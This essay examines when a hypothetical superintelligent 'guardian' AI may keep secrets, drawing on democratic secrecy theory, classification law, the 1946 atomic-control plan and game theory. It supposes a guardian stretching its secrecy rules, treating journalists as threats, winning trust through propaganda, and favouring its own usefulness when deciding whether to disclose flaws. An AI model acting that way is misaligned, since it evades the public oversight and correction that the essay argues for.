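Bohr was writing about states, which limits how far his letter applies to a guardian. In 1950, building a nuclear weapon took an enormous industrial effort, so openness mainly reassured governments about each other. It would not reassure anyone about a lone fanatic who could use the same information in a garage.

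In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann apply the argument about trust to a machine that resembles a guardian. They expect that advanced nanotechnology, built to atomic precision, could one day produce weapons that today's monitoring would miss. Their answer is an "active shield", a network of automatic systems that detect attacks and physically stop them. The systems would also watch one another and shut down any that malfunctioned. No single authority would run the network, but it would have an effective monopoly on force.

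They argue that people would trust such a shield only if its design were open source and its makers committed in advance to deploying it in many countries at once. They see an opportunity to do this because engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology long before they can build it, which would give rivals years to inspect the plans. There might be no such interval for a superintelligence, because developers train modern AI systems instead of specifying every part in advance, and they learn much of what a system can do by testing it after it exists.

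Neither argument proves that the public must see the design. Governments could satisfy one another by exchanging inspectors. But apart from hostile AI, governments are the most capable attackers a guardian would face. Once it had shown them its design, hiding the design from everyone else would protect it mainly against small groups and individuals. The guardian would therefore have to withstand attackers who had studied it. Cryptographers plan for such attackers by following Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except a small, replaceable key.

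### Watching the guardian back

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin proposed that people should be able to watch the powerful if the powerful can watch them. Peterson and colleagues describe his plan as surveillance combined with "sousveillance", or watching from below. They think it could limit abuses but would destroy privacy.

An open guardian has been compared with a system in which automatic monitors reveal nothing to any human unless somebody crosses a line that everyone has agreed on beforehand. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something like this with Thinthread, a program that filtered and encrypted the data it collected. Analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. The agency canceled Thinthread shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001,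 and eventually adopted a similar system without these protections. Because this happened in secret, the public had no chance to object. A guardian's safeguards could disappear just as quietly if only its operators knew about them.

Sandberg argues for reciprocity, with every expansion of surveillance power matched by at least as large an expansion of transparency and accountability. Governments often tell law-abiding citizens that they have nothing to fear from surveillance, and citizens can reply that the same is true of law-abiding governments and transparency.

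His main reason is that secrecy keeps mistakes from being corrected. In an open society, citizens can criticize any institution and change it if enough of them agree. This is slow and messy, but it exposes mistakes that the institution has missed. The closed parts of a society lack this process, so they can go wrong even when the people in them are honest and competent.

An institution that is sure of its good intentions may also come to see every investigation as an attack on those intentions. Sandberg adds that if it has powerful surveillance, it will easily find evidence to support its suspicions. A guardian would be especially prone to this, because a journalist looking for gaps in its coverage would behave much like a terrorist doing the same. The guardian might treat the journalist as a threat while sincerely trying to protect everyone.

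Mutual visibility would not make citizens equal to a far more capable guardian. The guardian might watch eight billion people at once, while a citizen could read perhaps a few pages of its records in an evening. But a guardian can publish its own conduct and keep everyone's private lives confidential, which would give people the useful part of Brin's plan without the harmful part.

### Publishing an AI's goals and rules

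Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the developers of advanced AI should be transparent about their work because they represent the interests of all future humans. He imagines a corporation called Omniscience that gives everyone a talking electronic companion connected to one central AI. The AI learns who influences whom and how ideas spread, and can then promote whatever policies benefit the company. Hibbard worries that people might never realize that a manipulative AI was the source of their troubles.

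The company's customers would gain little from seeing the AI's inner workings. Hibbard thinks its model of society would be far too complex for a human mind, and compares understanding it to finding the square root of a billion-digit number in one's head. In his story, even the chief executive gives up and tells the machine to maximize profits. That instruction is short, and anyone who read it would have good reason to worry. The public could likewise learn more about a guardian from a statement of its goals and of who may change them than from its code.

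Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, has published principles of this kind, which it calls a constitution and uses in training. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, says this approach gives people clear principles to examine and debate. But he objects that published principles do not reveal how the AI reached a particular decision, and that a private company chose them on everybody's behalf. He would have the public help draft a constitution through hearings and citizens' assemblies, and would require developers to train every frontier model in the country on it. A guardian's builders could likewise publish excellent rules without having the right to impose them on the world.

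Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that legitimacy is separate from alignment, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. His evidence is social media, which gave people far more ways to speak and organize but also made them ask why a few companies should set the rules.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful. People can hold this belief without good reason. A guardian skilled at propaganda could become legitimate in Abiri's sense by persuading everyone that its power was rightful. Anyone who wants the belief to rest on good reasons has to care how people came to hold it. Popularity is therefore no substitute for openness, which gives people a chance to examine the guardian and discover if their trust is mistaken.

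### When openness does not help

Governments can use openness to build trust without giving people any protection. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines how US states govern AI, using 49 documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina requires its agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to notify people whom the systems may affect, but the policy that requires the notice states that it creates no enforceable right. If AI contributes to a mistaken decision about someone's public assistance, she can use the ordinary appeals process. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force in the documents that gives her a specific right to learn about the AI's role, challenge it or have its error corrected.

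Inventories and published plans may make people trust the state's AI, and legislators may then assume that somebody has solved the problem. The study calls this danger "legitimacy before protection", using "legitimacy" in roughly Abiri's sense. It does not show that this has happened, but it proposes checking whether officials cite the state's AI dashboards or published AI plan as proof of protection, or as a reason to wait.

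US federal policy gives some reason to take the risk seriously. In 2020 the government told its agencies to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, opt-out, human review and appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept the lists, which let the government keep track of its own AI systems, along with appeals and human oversight, but dropped the requirements to notify people and let them opt out.

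The study suggests asking four questions about any rule: whom it affects, which harms anyone tracks, where people can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A guardian could publish every intervention it made and still answer only the first two. If it closed a chemist's laboratory by mistake, the chemist could read an accurate public account of the closure but have nobody to appeal to.

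A guardian could also look open by publishing material that almost nobody can understand. If it released the trillions of numbers that make up its neural network, most citizens would learn nothing from them, though attackers with powerful AI might.

Abiri does not think people need a full account of every decision. Where that is impossible, he recommends that those in charge publish stable principles stating what the system will and will not do, send short, plain explanations of decisions with serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to ask for a second look. The chemist might receive a page saying that her work could help someone make a dangerous virus and naming a body that could reopen her laboratory. She could understand the page without any training in AI, but she could not tell whether it gave the guardian's real reason, so the body that heard her appeal would need some way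 to check.

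## Secret contents under public rules

The middle position is that a guardian may hide particular facts if people have openly agreed to the rule for hiding them. For example, a law could let the body that hears the chemist's appeal read the guardian's real reason for closing her laboratory, but forbid it to repeat the reason to her. She would still not learn which step of her work was dangerous, but she would know that a published rule lets the guardian withhold that step, who has checked that the rule covers her case, and when she can ask again.

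### Publicity about secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the best-known version of this position in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they have never heard of, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. Thompson argues that a policy may be kept secret only if the decision to keep it secret is public. For example, a town can debate and vote on whether its police should use unmarked cars, without learning which cars they are.

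Unlike Kant, Thompson wants officials to actually announce their rule, so that people can argue about it and change it. He also considers making secrets temporary or partial. Neither is enough alone, because officials could still decide in secret how long to keep a secret or how much of it to hide.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops Thompson's remark that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness. People disagree about whether citizens need to know such things as the contents of diplomatic cables or officials' medical records. A legislature has to settle the question, and when it writes a law giving people access to some information, the same law defines what the government may withhold. The right to know and the permission to keep secrets then have the same democratic source. This argument works only if the legislature makes the decision,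 so a guardian that decided for itself what people were entitled to know could not use it.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones in 1988. Suppose a boss holds a closed-door meeting about an employee's performance. If the employee knows about the meeting but not what anyone said, its contents are a shallow secret, and she can ask about them or start looking for another job. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, its contents are a deep secret, and she can't respond.

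The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applies the distinction to governments. Because people in a government may know different amounts about a secret, he treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways. His main example is a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister.

The assassination plot becomes a shallower secret as more people learn that there is a secret. Who they are also matters. CIA officers tend to share a background and a habit of secrecy, whereas a few Justice Department lawyers might try to stop the plot, because assassination is illegal and their job is to enforce the law. Depth also depends on how much people know and how soon they know it. If the public hears of the plot the day after the killing, the secret was still deep, because nobody outside could influence the decision.

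Imagine two guardians that watch biology laboratories for signs of dangerous viruses. The covert guardian hides that it monitors them. The announced guardian tells everyone about the monitoring and hides only where the sensors are.

| Pozen's measure | Covert guardian | Announced guardian |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know something is hidden | A dozen engineers | Anyone who reads the news |
| What sorts of people know | Colleagues with the same employer and training | Scientists, legislators, judges and journalists |
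| How much they know | Outsiders know nothing | Outsiders know the purpose, the kind of sensor and what happens after an alarm |
| How soon they know | After a leak, perhaps years later | Before anyone installs a sensor |

Suppose each guardian wrongly seizes a shipment of harmless bacteria. Under the announced guardian, the microbiologist who ordered it can suspect a false alarm and complain. Under the covert guardian, she blames the courier. Pozen points out that deep secrets make people mistake a plan for chance. Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits are also of little use to her, because she has to know roughly what she is looking for before she can use either.

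A disadvantage of announcing the guardian is that an attacker who has heard about the sensors may work in a garage to avoid them. If the guardian were covert, he might have walked past one and been detected.

A shallow secret is also easier to guess. In December 2026 the US government said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use, but did not say which. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what followed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the National Security Agency's new guidance flagged and inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. The head of Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed and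 expensive upgrades. But if the government had hidden the existence of the discoveries, nobody would have known to hurry.

How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that the government was developing weapons, but hardly any could have expected an atomic bomb. The bomb program could be described as a shallow secret about weapons or a deep secret about nuclear physics. Pozen has no general solution, but he looks at whether the public information gave people meaningful notice. A guardian that announced only that it "takes steps against biological threats" would not have given meaningful notice of its sensors. It would have to disclose, for example, that it samples the air in laboratories, and whether it also reads the scientists' email.

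Pozen would have officials share a secret as widely as possible even when they cannot tell the public. They should tell the legislature or, if that is impossible, other agencies, and failing that, more people in their own agency. The announced guardian could follow this principle by giving its sensor map to a panel of judges and biologists.

### What a working rule contains

The main American model is Executive Order 13526, President Barack Obama's rule for classified information. Its preamble, in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), states that democratic principles require the government to inform people of its activities, but that national defense has always required some confidentiality.

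The order limits who may classify information and on what grounds. According to The IT Law Wiki, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate may do so. They must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they must be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of several listed categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they should leave the information unclassified.

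Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. The White House's 1982 order on national security information already contained this ban, along with one on classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. A guardian would need the first ban to stop its operators from hiding a botched raid, and the second to stop them from classifying all of biology as weapons research.

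Secrets under the order also expire. The official sets a date or event for release, usually within 10 years and at most 25. Agencies can keep some records secret longer, such as those that would identify a confidential informant or reveal key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. Most information about the design of nuclear weapons falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which sets no expiry date. So the American government has not settled on a time limit for the kind of knowledge a guardian would most want to hide.

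An official with clearance who thinks a document should not be secret can challenge its classification, and any citizen can ask an agency to review a document she can identify. A panel drawn from several agencies hears appeals. A judge can also review whether officials followed the order, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified documents only if they "are in fact properly classified" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*).

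One weakness of the order as a model is that one person can rewrite it. Pozen reports a proposal from the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser that presidents should have to publish a notice whenever they change, suspend or waive a published executive order. Without such a notice, people may be reading a rule that no longer applies. A guardian's rule should come from a legislature or a treaty, so the operators cannot change it alone.

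Revealing some secrets would protect people. When an American agency finds a flaw in a piece of software, it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which a board with members from several agencies considers questions such as how many people use the software, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

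In 2017 the White House published the unclassified parts of the charter for this process, to show outsiders who sits on the board and that agencies responsible for protecting people take part. The public still does not learn which flaws the government keeps secret. Soghoian thinks the process is biased, but outsiders have little data to check this. The charter also allows exceptions for flaws that an agency learned about under a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders cannot see how many flaws are exempted this way.

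A guardian would face the same choice about AI. Suppose it finds a flaw that would let it shut down a widely used AI system. It could tell the developer, who would fix the flaw so that criminals could no longer exploit it, or it could keep quiet so that it could disable the system if the system turned hostile. A guardian that decided such cases alone would give great weight to its own usefulness, so the board should include people whose job is to protect the system's users.

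Combining these models, a rule for the announced guardian might contain these provisions:

- The guardian may withhold a sensor's location if somebody could use the location to avoid the sensor.
- It may not withhold a location to hide an error or an illegal search.
- It must publish each location five years after installing the sensor, unless an outside panel extends the period and publishes the number of extensions.
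- Anyone who has lost property or had to stop work because of an alarm may appeal to the panel, which can see the full map.
- Every year the guardian must publish how many sensors it has, how many alarms they raised and how many were false.

An attacker would learn very little from this rule that helps him, and a legislature could debate every line of it.

### Releasing knowledge in stages

These American rules govern one country's secrets. Pozen notes that a government owes less disclosure to foreigners than to its own citizens. But a guardian of all humanity would have no foreigners, so it would need a secrecy rule that rival states could accept.

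The closest historical design is in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946. Dean Acheson, the US undersecretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. The State Department published the report that March, so anyone could read the plan for handling the secrets.

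The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants owned by individual nations, because a country could use much of the same material and equipment to make either electricity or bombs. They proposed giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. It alone would mine uranium, enrich it and run the reactors that produce plutonium in quantity. Nations could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine.

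If only the Authority could mine uranium, violations would be easier to recognize, because any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to work out what a mine's owner intended, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it could recognize new dangers before anyone else exploited them. Its plants would be spread among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive advantage.

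The United States could reveal its knowledge in stages. Negotiators would need some scientific facts to judge the plan. The Authority would then need to know about ores before it could take over the mines, and about production plants before it could run them. The knowledge needed to build bombs could come later. The consultants believed that international control could not last unless countries eventually shared their knowledge.

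The plan failed. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet government wanted a ban on atomic weapons first. The American schedule would have required it to open its territory to the Authority while the United States still had bombs. Probably no schedule would have satisfied Stalin, who was building a bomb of his own. But the Soviet objection was reasonable, because the United States would largely have controlled when it gave up its secrets.

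A guardian's builders could avoid part of this problem by tying each release to an event that other governments can confirm. They might publish the guardian's mandate before switching it on, and give other governments its screening methods once every major supplier of synthetic DNA had installed the screening software. They would release the genetic sequences of the worst viruses last, if ever. Under the 1946 plan, the Authority could have controlled the uranium and plutonium even after everyone had the knowledge, an advantage that a guardian might lack.

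### Stretching the rule

One objection to the middle position is that whoever applies the rule in secret can stretch it. Suppose the law lets a guardian hide "sensor locations". In the first year, its operators withhold a map of 200 sensors. Later they withhold the type of sensor, because an expert who knew the type could work out where the sensors must be. Then they withhold the names of the buildings they monitor, since those are locations too. By the tenth year, outsiders can't tell whether there are sensors in private homes, even though each step had a plausible reason and the wording of the law never changed.

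After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration secretly decided that the president could order electronic surveillance of Americans that violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anyone could read the act, but the public did not know how the administration interpreted the president's duty to follow it.

One answer is to publish the interpretations as well. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. Pozen similarly recommends that officials report their legal interpretations, because what a president thinks he is allowed to do is a good clue to what he will do. A guardian's operators could announce that they now count any home with a centrifuge as a laboratory without revealing any of their sensors.

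Pozen also mentions Sweden, where government departments list their documents in an official register even when they withhold the contents. If a guardian's register grew from 200 secret items to 9,000, people would ask why. Somebody still has to check that the entries are accurate. Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, wants "another pair of eyes" from outside the authority concealing the information. Governments' habit of classifying too much is a reason to choose that outside reviewer carefully. Cryptographic proofs might make some of this checking possible without revealing the contents.

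Emergencies are harder to handle. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that limits based on necessity tend to erode. If a law permits extra secrecy once a threat is grave enough, each new kind of threat that the law did not foresee becomes a reason to lower the threshold. The British government, for example, vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war under a power meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant Cabinet meetings would always seem exceptional. A guardian might meet unforeseen threats every month, and each could become a reason to lower the threshold again.

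Mokrosinska proposes that we stop treating such secrecy as authorized. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act, with reasons available in advance, and vindicating it, when people later have no reason to regret it. On this view, operators who exceed the rule in an emergency have broken it, and the public may forgive them afterwards. This gives them a reason to break it rarely. But it works only if they must eventually confess and the public can tell whether the emergency was real. If a guardian says it stopped a plague that nobody saw, an outside panel would have to examine the evidence before anyone could sensibly forgive the guardian.

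### Consenting to the unimaginable

The other main objection concerns consent. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, writes that citizens cannot authorize what the state prevents them from knowing about. Thompson suggests that citizens might have consented to some secret policies if given the chance, but officials who have never asked them are poorly placed to judge whether they would have.

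Pozen replies that people can consent in stages. They can first decide what kinds of secrets officials may keep, then accept that they will not see particular decisions, and later judge those decisions when the secrets come out. People regularly consent to surgery this way. A patient knows what sort of operation she is agreeing to but does not approve each cut.

Pozen thinks this reply fails for deep secrets, because people cannot meaningfully agree to actions they have no idea about. He compares a vote to permit such secrets to a vote to give up the right to vote. His example of an unimaginable policy is the US government's radiation experiments on people during the Second World War. Americans knew their government was keeping military secrets, but this gave them no warning that it might test radiation on people.

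A superintelligence could surprise people far more. Suppose citizens approve "monitoring of laboratories" and picture a box on the wall that samples the air. The guardian then invents a harmless bacterium that lives in scientists' lungs and changes color when a dangerous virus is present. The wording may cover this, but nobody who voted for the law had anything like it in mind.

The best reply is a rule that lists the permitted kinds of action and forbids everything else. The guardian would then have to ask the public before using the bacterium. It could say that it wanted to place a living sensor inside people's bodies without revealing the species or the color change. People could refuse without knowing those details. If a threat could not wait for a vote, an outside panel might approve the new method for 90 days, after which the guardian would have to stop or ask the public.

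The reply doesn't cover a method that stops working once people know that such a method exists. The guardian would have to give it up or use it with only the panel's knowledge. For cases like this, Pozen suggests as rules of thumb that deep secrecy is less objectionable when officials have clear authority to act in the area, the situation is a crisis, the aim is narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would be very harmful, and the officials admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. A guardian that used the method for two weeks against a spreading plague and then published an account could meet all of these conditions. If it were still using the method in secret 30 years later, it would be hard to argue that the situation was still a crisis.

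## Whether attackers gain from knowing the defense

Secrecy rules are worth having only if some of the secrets protect people. Advocates of secrecy assume that attackers become much more dangerous once they learn how a guardian's defenses work. Soldiers have usually agreed, but cryptographers have usually rejected this assumption.

### Ciphers and troopships

American posters in the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships", because a sailor who mentioned his troopship's departure time in a bar might help a German submarine find it.

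Cryptographers follow nearly the opposite rule, Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 as one of six principles for military ciphers, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "The enemy knows the system being used". Computer-security experts now use "security by obscurity" as an insult.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, admit that obscurity can help. If engineers build the best system they can and then hide the design, attackers must also work out how it functions. They object to relying on obscurity, because a hidden design can give its owners a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from pointing out mistakes.

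So the principle leaves room for secrets. *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. An organization can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage, but it can rarely change its whole method. And if a computer picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how hard it is to guess. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Nobody can do this calculation for a method, because it would require knowing what an attacker will think of.

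CITP argues that a navy can't disclose its defense and keep only a key secret, so it must hide its troopship's route. But the route can work like a key. The navy could announce that it picks one of 500 routes at random and hide only the one it picked. A guardian could do the same with its inspections.

### When hiding a defense works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to work out when each tradition is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

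| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example for a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The encryption method it uses for its messages |
| Military | High | Low | The laboratory it will inspect tomorrow |
| Information sharing | High | High | A gap in the screening software that every DNA supplier uses |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The street address of its headquarters |

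A guardian that found a gap in the screening software should tell the suppliers and nobody else. This could work with 40 suppliers, but it would probably fail if a million laboratories needed the warning, because somebody would leak it.

To explain the value of hiding a defense, Swire uses the example of a pit covered by leaves, which he developed in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit falls in. A high wall works just as well if everyone can see it. Whether a defense is more like the pit or the wall depends on several things.

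One factor is how well hiding works against a first attack. Hiding works well for the hidden pit and for some complicated systems. Suppose an attacker can black out a country only by destroying three of its five control centers in a particular order. He can't rehearse the attack, so he may have to get the order wrong before he can discover it.

The number of attacks also matters, because a trap that fools the first ten attackers will probably not fool the next 10,000. In 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers each month.

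Repetition helps attackers only if they learn from it. A trespasser who sees the leaves covering a pit give way will step around it next time, and he can tell his friends. Video-game players similarly post instructions for beating a new game almost as soon as it appears. But a burglar who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about the defense.

Defenders can lose this advantage by acting on what they see. In 1917 British intelligence decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to read it without the Germans finding out that Britain could read German codes, so they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. A guardian that raided a laboratory as soon as a sensor detected a virus would show attackers where its sensors were. If the danger allowed, it could wait for a routine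 inspection instead.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can need far fewer of them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an attacker who has to get past *n* layers of defense, where each attempt on a layer has a chance *p* of succeeding. If he starts from scratch each time, he needs about 1/*p*^*n* attempts. If he remembers how he beat each layer and can always beat it again, he fails only *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times on average. With ten layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts, the attacker who starts from scratch needs about ten billion attempts, while the one who remembers fails about 90 times.

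Adam Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, warns that defenders who underestimate how much attackers are learning will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to figure something out. Swire replies that this learning is often hard to estimate, but that surveillance is one clear case where secrecy helps.

Defenders can also make what attackers have learned useless by changing the defense. If the owner of the pit fills it in every night and digs another somewhere at random, knowing where it was yesterday doesn't help an attacker. Swire suggests that software companies might ship millions of slightly different versions of a program, so that a virus that can infect one version may not infect the others. But constant changes can introduce new bugs and annoy the people affected.

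Finally, openness can help get flaws fixed. Outsiders may notice a flaw that the owner missed, and the owner has more reason to fix a flaw that everyone knows about. Openness helps less in this way if the owner has already fixed everything it can.

A guardian would have many defenses, and they would score differently:

| | Software that screens DNA orders | Hidden air sensors in laboratories |
|---|---|---|
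| Does hiding work against a first attack? | Partly, because the attacker doesn't know which orders it will refuse | Yes, because he doesn't know where to avoid |
| How many attacks? | Perhaps thousands, since an order is cheap | Few, since each needs a laboratory and dangerous material |
| Do attackers learn and share? | Yes, because every refusal is a clue | Very little, if the alarm is silent |
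| Can the guardian change it? | Yes, but every supplier has to install the update | Yes, by moving the sensors |
| Can outsiders help to repair it? | Yes, biologists can look for gaps | They can test the type of sensor without knowing the locations |

By these criteria, the guardian should publish how the screening software works and let biologists improve it, though it might still withhold a list of dangerous sequences that could guide an attacker. It should hide where the sensors are.

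The case for secrecy is stronger for the guardian's own code than for most software. Hackers can practice on popular programs because they can buy copies to experiment on. If the operators published the guardian's code, a state with enough computers could run a copy and rehearse thousands of attacks unnoticed before its first real one. Foreign inspectors who examined the code without taking a copy would gain much less of this advantage.

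Some security experts reject Swire's comparisons altogether. Dave Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, told him that physical analogies mislead because people can tell when someone has stolen their chair but not always when someone has hacked their computer. This is a reason for a guardian not to depend on secrecy. A thief could copy a hidden design without taking the original, and the guardian might rely on the secret for years after losing it.

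### What happens when defenders publish flaws

Software companies regularly publish flaws in their products, usually along with a fix, and researchers can check whether this helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported.

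A more recent study found a better result for defenders with powerful AI. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms mainly with Chinese firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

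The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the program. The share fell partly because the firms disclosed far more flaws while the number that attackers exploited did not change. This still suggests that hundreds of extra disclosures gave attackers little they could use. But Mosk cannot see whether customers installed the fixes, and Anthropic did not choose the firms at random.

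Mosk also found that outside help became less important. Many companies pay independent researchers who report flaws. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. If this pattern holds for a superintelligence, outsiders would find few ordinary bugs it had missed, which weakens one of the main security arguments for publishing its code. They might still find faults that the superintelligence or its builders had a motive to leave.

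The two studies are compatible because publishing a flaw with a fix is very different from publishing one without. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a similar finding from research on terrorism. Shapiro and Siegel found that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to already have the information, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. A guardian should therefore repair a weakness before announcing it. If no repair is possible, the case for hiding the weakness depends on how long it will stay hidden.

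### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Game theory can show which part of a defense needs to stay secret. Suppose a guardian has one guard and two sites to protect. If an attacker strikes an unguarded site, the guardian loses 10 points at site A or 4 points at site B. If the site is guarded, the guardian loses nothing. The attacker gains whatever the guardian loses.

If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and the guardian loses 4. If the guard always stands at B, the guardian loses 10. It can do better by choosing the site at random each day. Let *p* be the probability that the guard is at A:

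- An attack on A costs the guardian 10(1 − *p*) on average.
- An attack on B costs it 4*p* on average.

The attacker will choose the larger average loss, so the guardian should make the two equal. Setting 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p* gives *p* = 5/7. The average loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, wherever the attacker goes.

The guardian can publish these odds. An attacker who knows that the guard is at A five days out of seven still can't average more than 20/7.

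But it must hide each day's draw. If the attacker can see where the guard is, he attacks B on five days out of seven and gains 4, and attacks A on the other two and gains 10. The average loss doubles to 40/7, or about 5.71, which is more than the loss of 4 from openly keeping the guard at A every day.

A guardian could try to gain more by hiding the odds as well. Suppose it secretly leaves the guard at A every day, and the attacker, not knowing this, tosses a coin to choose a site. He meets the guard half the time and takes B the other half, so the average loss is 2. If he finds out, he will always attack B, and the loss rises to 4. Compared with publishing the 5/7 rule, the guardian gains 0.86 if the plan stays secret and loses 1.14 if it doesn't.

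In other games, announcing a strategy makes the guardian better off. Suppose that a guardian decides whether to inspect a laboratory, and the laboratory decides whether to follow the safety rules. Each cell gives the guardian's payoff first and the laboratory's second:

| | Laboratory cuts corners | Laboratory follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian stays away | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Guardian inspects | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

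Inspecting always lowers the guardian's payoff by 1, so if it makes no promises, it won't inspect, whatever it expects the laboratory to do. The laboratory can work this out, so it cuts corners, and the guardian's payoff is 2.

If the guardian publicly commits to inspecting every day, the laboratory follows the rules and the guardian gets 3. It can do better by announcing that it will toss a coin each morning and inspect on heads. Cutting corners and following the rules are then equally good for the laboratory. If the laboratory follows the rules, the guardian gets 3 on days it inspects and 4 on days it doesn't, for an average of 3.5. To be safe, the guardian could announce a 51 percent chance of inspection, which makes following the rules strictly better for the laboratory and lowers the guardian's average only to 3.49. The payoffs come from *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*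 (2006), by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm.

The announcement works only if the laboratory believes it. Each morning the guardian would save 1 by staying away, so it needs to show that it really tosses the coin. It could publish a record of its inspections at the end of every year. If it had inspected on only 12 days out of 250, everyone would know it had cheated.

Visible defenses can also steer attackers. *Choosing What to Protect* models how a defender should divide resources among several locations. In the model, strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely, so the defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended. A guardian might protect its most dangerous laboratories so visibly that attackers try somewhere they can do less harm. People living near the undefended site would have grounds to object.

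### Weak points that only the guardian knows

These results assume that the attacker knows how valuable and vulnerable each site is. Secrecy is more useful if he doesn't. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) report that in a model where both sides know everything about the game, the defender always does at least as well by disclosing its defenses truthfully as by hiding them. When the defender knows something about itself that the attacker doesn't, secrecy or even deception can be better. In the model in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011), the defender can tell the truth, lie or say nothing.

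The political scientist Robert Powell recognized that visible defenses can reveal weaknesses. If a guardian sends extra guards to a laboratory with a broken lock, it protects the laboratory but also shows attackers which lock is broken. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) concludes that the defender should usually spend as though it knew nothing about the weakness. But if an extra dollar buys more safety at the weak site than elsewhere, protecting the site may be worth the risk of revealing the weakness.

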